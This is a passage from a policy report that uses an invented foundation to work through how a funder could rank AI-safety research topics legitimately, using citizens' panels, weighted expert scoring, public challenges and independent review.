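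The Irish government may reject a citizens' assembly's recommendations but has to say why, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. The foundation likewise promises to give reasons if it rejects any of its top ten topics. This should also help with recruitment, because Chwalisz found, in a report for the OECD, that commitment from decision makers was a key reason for high response rates and low dropout. If staff cannot name a single grant that the ranking might change, they should not go ahead with the ranking.

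Staff could write the list of topics alone, which is quick and keeps the topics comparable, but they will miss whatever their own circle misses. An open call finds more topics, but many of them overlap. The foundation does both. Staff publish 25 topics, take proposals for two weeks, and end up with 30. They also publish a log of what happened to each proposal beside the list. The checklist by Jansen and colleagues can help them think of people who might be harmed and have not been heard.

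Members of the public can contribute here too. *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research* (2025) reports that a jury in the German state of Baden-Württemberg asked the science minister for a collection point for AI research proposals. The foundation's web form is a small version of this. If the log shows that staff merged or rejected every outside proposal, the call was probably for show.

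### Choosing criteria and weights

The foundation recruits a public panel by lottery to set the weights. Using staff or experts would cost less, but they would be making value judgements on behalf of everyone whom AI may harm. The foundation proposes three kinds of harm for research to reduce: deaths on a large scale, serious harm to individuals (such as fraud), and concentration of power. At its first weekend meeting, the panel can add or remove kinds of harm. At its second, each member divides 100 points among the kinds on the revised list.

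The panel finishes setting the weights before anyone sees the experts' scores, so that people can't choose weights that make their favourite topic win. It gives no weight to feasibility, because the foundation multiplies a project's benefit by its chance of success, and a project with no chance scores zero. CHNRI adds answerability to the other criteria instead, so a hopeless project can still earn points for importance.

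In *How much does a citizens' jury cost?*, the British participation charity Involve says that a jury usually has 12 to 30 people, lasts two to seven days and costs £60,000 to £200,000. It warns that so few people cannot come close to being representative. A full citizens' assembly would be more representative, but the Institute for Government gives averages of 85 members, 17 weeks from first meeting to last, and £758,094 (based only on the organisers who reported a cost). Seventeen weeks is too long for a twelve-week exercise, so the foundation settles for 24 people and four days.

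### What public panels on AI have done

Public panels on AI are no longer unusual. Connected by Data (2026), a British organisation that promotes public involvement in decisions about data, has collected over 80 case studies of public participation in AI.

One of its own projects shows that twelve weeks is long enough. In late 2023, 11 people chosen by lottery spent four days in London at the AI Summit Fringe, a set of events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. They questioned experts and made seven recommendations. The panel took six weeks from design to delivery (Connected by Data, 2024). The director of the firm that ran the sessions had worried that six weeks was too short to do it properly, but afterwards thought it had worked. The organisers say the panel cost relatively little and is still influencing policy discussions, but they don't give a figure for the cost or name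 a decision that the panel changed.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a larger panel that a technical university ran in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for four days of meetings. The volunteers were more likely to have a degree than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted lottery selected 40 of the volunteers and partly corrected for these differences. At the same ratio of letters to places, the foundation would need to send about 4,200 letters to fill its 24 places.

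The Swiss panel made 20 proposals, which nobody had promised to answer. One asked for sustainable funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient. An EPFL professor had given the introductory talk and spoken again at the expert hearings. The panel members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and most people in the earlier survey trusted universities, so the panel might well have made this proposal without hearing from the professor. Still, the foundation should not let its own staff and grantees be the panel's only briefers.

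A Belgian panel went worse, at least according to two academics who watched it. In 2024, 60 citizens met for three weekends to develop a vision for AI in Europe. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, report that the organisers gave no initial briefing on what AI is, but handed out a list of books and films that included a book by Microsoft's president. The more than 40 experts included no one from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers thought the early sessions had been too critical of AI, so they changed the mix of experts for the last one. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mainly built support for existing policy. They are strong critics of such panels, and other observers might have been kinder, but changing the experts because of what members are starting to think is a clear sign that a panel has gone wrong.

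American organisers have used larger groups. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together 503 people from the United States and India, with Microsoft and other companies as partners. Stanford FSI reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier uses with safeguards. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. It compared them with control groups, which help to show how much the sessions themselves changed people's minds.

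None of these panels seems to have set weights for a research ranking or changed how anyone spends research money. They show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly within a few days, but the foundation would be the first to find out whether weights set by such a panel are useful to a funder.

### When almost everyone is affected

AI could affect nearly everyone alive, as well as people not yet born, and no panel can represent them all. The foundation draws its panel's 24 members from one country because it has no time to recruit in several. People elsewhere can propose topics and challenge the results, but they have no say over the weights. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes that funders support local assemblies around the world and the institutions needed to connect them. Given several years, that would be a better approach, but it would cost far more than one panel.

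To account for future people, the foundation asks each member to set the weights twice, once on behalf of people alive today and once on behalf of someone born in 2060. It publishes both averages, uses their midpoint, and shows how the ranking would change if it used either average instead. This takes half a day of the panel's time. Members can only guess what people born in 2060 will care about, but leaving them out would also be a choice about how much they matter.

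A small panel's weights are also imprecise. Suppose members' answers for one kind of harm have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 24 answers then has a standard error of 20 ÷ √24, or about 4 points. A second panel could easily choose a weight 5 points higher or lower, so the foundation should check whether its top topics would still rank highest after a change of that size.

### Scoring the topics and using company experts

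The foundation asks all 48 experts to score all 30 topics and to leave blanks where they know too little. Specialists know most about their own fields, but if they scored only those, the field with the most generous scorers would win. The experts estimate each topic's chance of success and how much success would reduce each kind of harm, from 0 to 1. They also explain their highest and lowest scores in a sentence each.

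The panel's final weights are 50 points for large-scale deaths, 20 for harm to individuals and 30 for concentration of power. Two of the topics score as follows.

| | Containing AI agents | Tracking who controls powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in large-scale deaths (weight 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reduction in harm to individuals (weight 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reduction in concentration of power (weight 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
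| Weighted benefit | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Final score | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Many of the best-qualified scorers work for AI companies, and leaving them out would lose people who know how unreleased systems behave. But including too many would let companies steer money away from research that could embarrass them, or towards work they would otherwise have to pay for. It could also damage public confidence, since 10 percent of people in the Swiss survey trusted technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57 percent for universities.

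The foundation therefore gives company employees at most 12 of the 48 places, asks every expert to declare any shares in AI companies, and publishes the ranking with and without the company employees' scores. If the 12 give a topic 0.9 on some question and the other 36 give it 0.6, the average is 0.675, which is 0.075 higher than it would be without the company employees. With half the places, they would have raised it by 0.15. The cap means the foundation gets less inside knowledge, and a few people may refuse to declare their shares. If the top five changes when staff remove the company employees' scores, they should find out why before anyone relies on the ranking, because the company employees may know something that the others don't.

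On 28 May the foundation publishes the scores, the reasons and the main disagreements. Most of the experts who doubted the project on tracking control of AI said that companies would refuse to share their records. An outsider can respond to a reason this specific. Published reasons fail their purpose if they are so vague that staff could swap them between topics without anyone noticing.

### Reasons that are dangerous to publish

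Publishing some of the reasons for a ranking could help someone do harm. Suppose experts gave a high score to research on safeguards against biological weapons because they know of a specific way to defeat the current safeguards. Publishing that reason would be reckless, but a blanket exception for "security" would let the foundation hide anything awkward.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those who govern are using their power legitimately. Those in power can sometimes show this by explaining their system for making decisions, without explaining every decision. Lazar is writing about power that governs people, especially through computer systems, so his argument applies to a private foundation only by analogy.

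The foundation puts the dangerous details in a confidential annex. It publishes the rule for what goes in the annex, the number of topics affected and the general kind of danger. A security reviewer with no stake in the grants reads the annex, moves anything merely embarrassing back into the public report, and signs a statement saying whether the reasons in the annex support the scores. If someone challenges one of these topics, the reviewer must also argue the challenger's case, because the challenger cannot answer reasons she has not seen.

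This takes five days' work and costs $5,000. The larger drawback is that the public has to trust the reviewer. An annex covering two of 30 topics is tolerable, but one covering ten probably contains much that the foundation just didn't want to defend.

### Challenges, the revised list and the reply

Anyone may submit a challenge of up to two pages within two weeks. NICE allows 15 working days, and a longer period would be fairer to people who hear about the ranking late, but it would make the foundation miss its deadline. The foundation posts each challenge as it arrives so that supporters of other topics can respond. The reviewers rule on challenges as they come in, which leaves time to correct the scores.

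On 3 June a researcher points out that a regulator agreed in March to share company records with academics. The experts had overlooked this when they scored the project on tracking control of AI. The reviewers uphold her challenge and ask the experts to estimate the chance of success again. The experts raise their estimate from 0.4 to 0.65, so the project's final score becomes 0.45 × 0.65, or about 0.29, and it overtakes the project on containing agents.

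If every challenge comes from a researcher, the foundation has probably not reached anyone else. It should call a few consumer groups and unions in the first week instead of waiting to hear from them.

Staff revise the list by changing only the disputed scores, because repeating the whole exercise would take weeks, although it would treat all the topics alike. They publish the old and new lists side by side with a reason for every change, since a topic that moves without explanation suggests that somebody has been adjusting the list in private.

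The board then replies, since its members approve the grants. The two topics are so close that a small change in the weights would reverse them. If the panel had moved 8 points from concentration of power to large-scale deaths, containing agents would have scored higher, by 0.29 to 0.26. The board therefore says it regards them as tied, and it funds both. It rejects another of the top ten, explaining that a different funder has just paid for the same work.

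A reply like this is much more useful than a general promise, because an assessor can compare it with the grants that the foundation's staff, before the ranking began, expected to make. If they match exactly, the ranking may have changed nothing. *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, published by Belgium's Permanent Representation to the EU, reports that when the Belgian panel presented its conclusions, the prime minister told its members that "it is up to us to continue the work". That promise is too general for anyone to check whether the government has kept it.

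### A field that changes within months

Some of the scores may already be wrong by the time the grants go out. Consulting people can also slow the process. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* reports that involving residents continuously in a city project added months to the normal timeline. The foundation avoids much of this delay by recruiting the panel while staff are still drawing up the list.

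The foundation also keeps $3 million in reserve and leaves the challenge form open all year. Anyone who files a challenge after June has to show that something has changed, such as a failed experiment or a new kind of AI system. The outside reviewers answer within 15 working days, and the foundation can pay for any new priority from the reserve. This takes about two staff days a month plus the reviewers' fees, and the $3 million funds no research until the foundation draws on it.

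The panel need not meet every time the topics are scored, because its views on how much deaths matter compared with concentration of power should change more slowly than experts' estimates of what is feasible. The foundation could reasonably have the topics scored again every six months but keep the same weights for two years, unless something happens that makes people see the harms differently.

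### A light version for a smaller sum

A funder with $500,000 can follow the same steps for 10 topics in four weeks. It publishes its purpose and draft list in the first week, and 12 experts score the topics in the second week. Anyone may challenge the results in the third week, and one outsider rules on the challenges. The funder replies in the fourth week. Fifteen staff days, $200 for each expert and $1,000 for the outsider come to $12,400, or about 2.5 percent of the funder's $500,000.

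A funder using the light version cannot afford its own public panel. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny, a British charity, reports that even small citizens' juries can cost £25,000 to £30,000, more than twice the light version's budget. The funder can borrow weights from a larger funder's panel if that panel considered the same kinds of harm. If no such panel exists, it can publish the ranking under several sets of weights and explain which it prefers.

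Twelve experts are too few to put ten topics in a reliable order, so the funder should sort the topics into three groups (fund, perhaps fund, and don't fund) and give its own reasons for choosing within the middle group.

### The cheapest condition and the hardest

Publicity is the cheapest condition to add to current practice. It costs $14,000 in the invented case, including the security reviewer, and organisers who have already finished a ranking could do it for less. For example, Gekker and colleagues must already have the effort ratings missing from their tables, and a funder's staff usually write down some reasons before approving a grant.

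Hearing challenges and revising the list cost the foundation about $26,000. The panel costs $168,000 including staff time, but the relevance condition does not strictly require one. A funder could meet the condition for less by defending its criteria in writing and answering the objections.

Enforcement is the hardest condition to meet, even though it costs little money, because the foundation has to give someone else power over itself. If the foundation chooses its reviewers and can dismiss them, rejected researchers have little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang make a similar point about AI companies in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that evaluators cannot reassure a company's rivals if the company engages them and sets the limits they judge it against.

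The foundation therefore asks a university to appoint the reviewers and pays their fees in advance. The reviewers can publish a report without the foundation's permission and delay its grants by up to two weeks if it skips a step. A delay could hurt a small organisation waiting for money, so the foundation may make emergency grants in the meantime if it explains them publicly.

Several funders could also share a permanent public body to check on all of them. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that reviewing whether institutions have acted legitimately is a natural job for a citizens' assembly, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for the British government to set up a permanent one on AI. If it cost as much as the average assembly, five funders would pay about £152,000 each. They could easily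 afford this, but each would have to accept public criticism from a body it could not close down.
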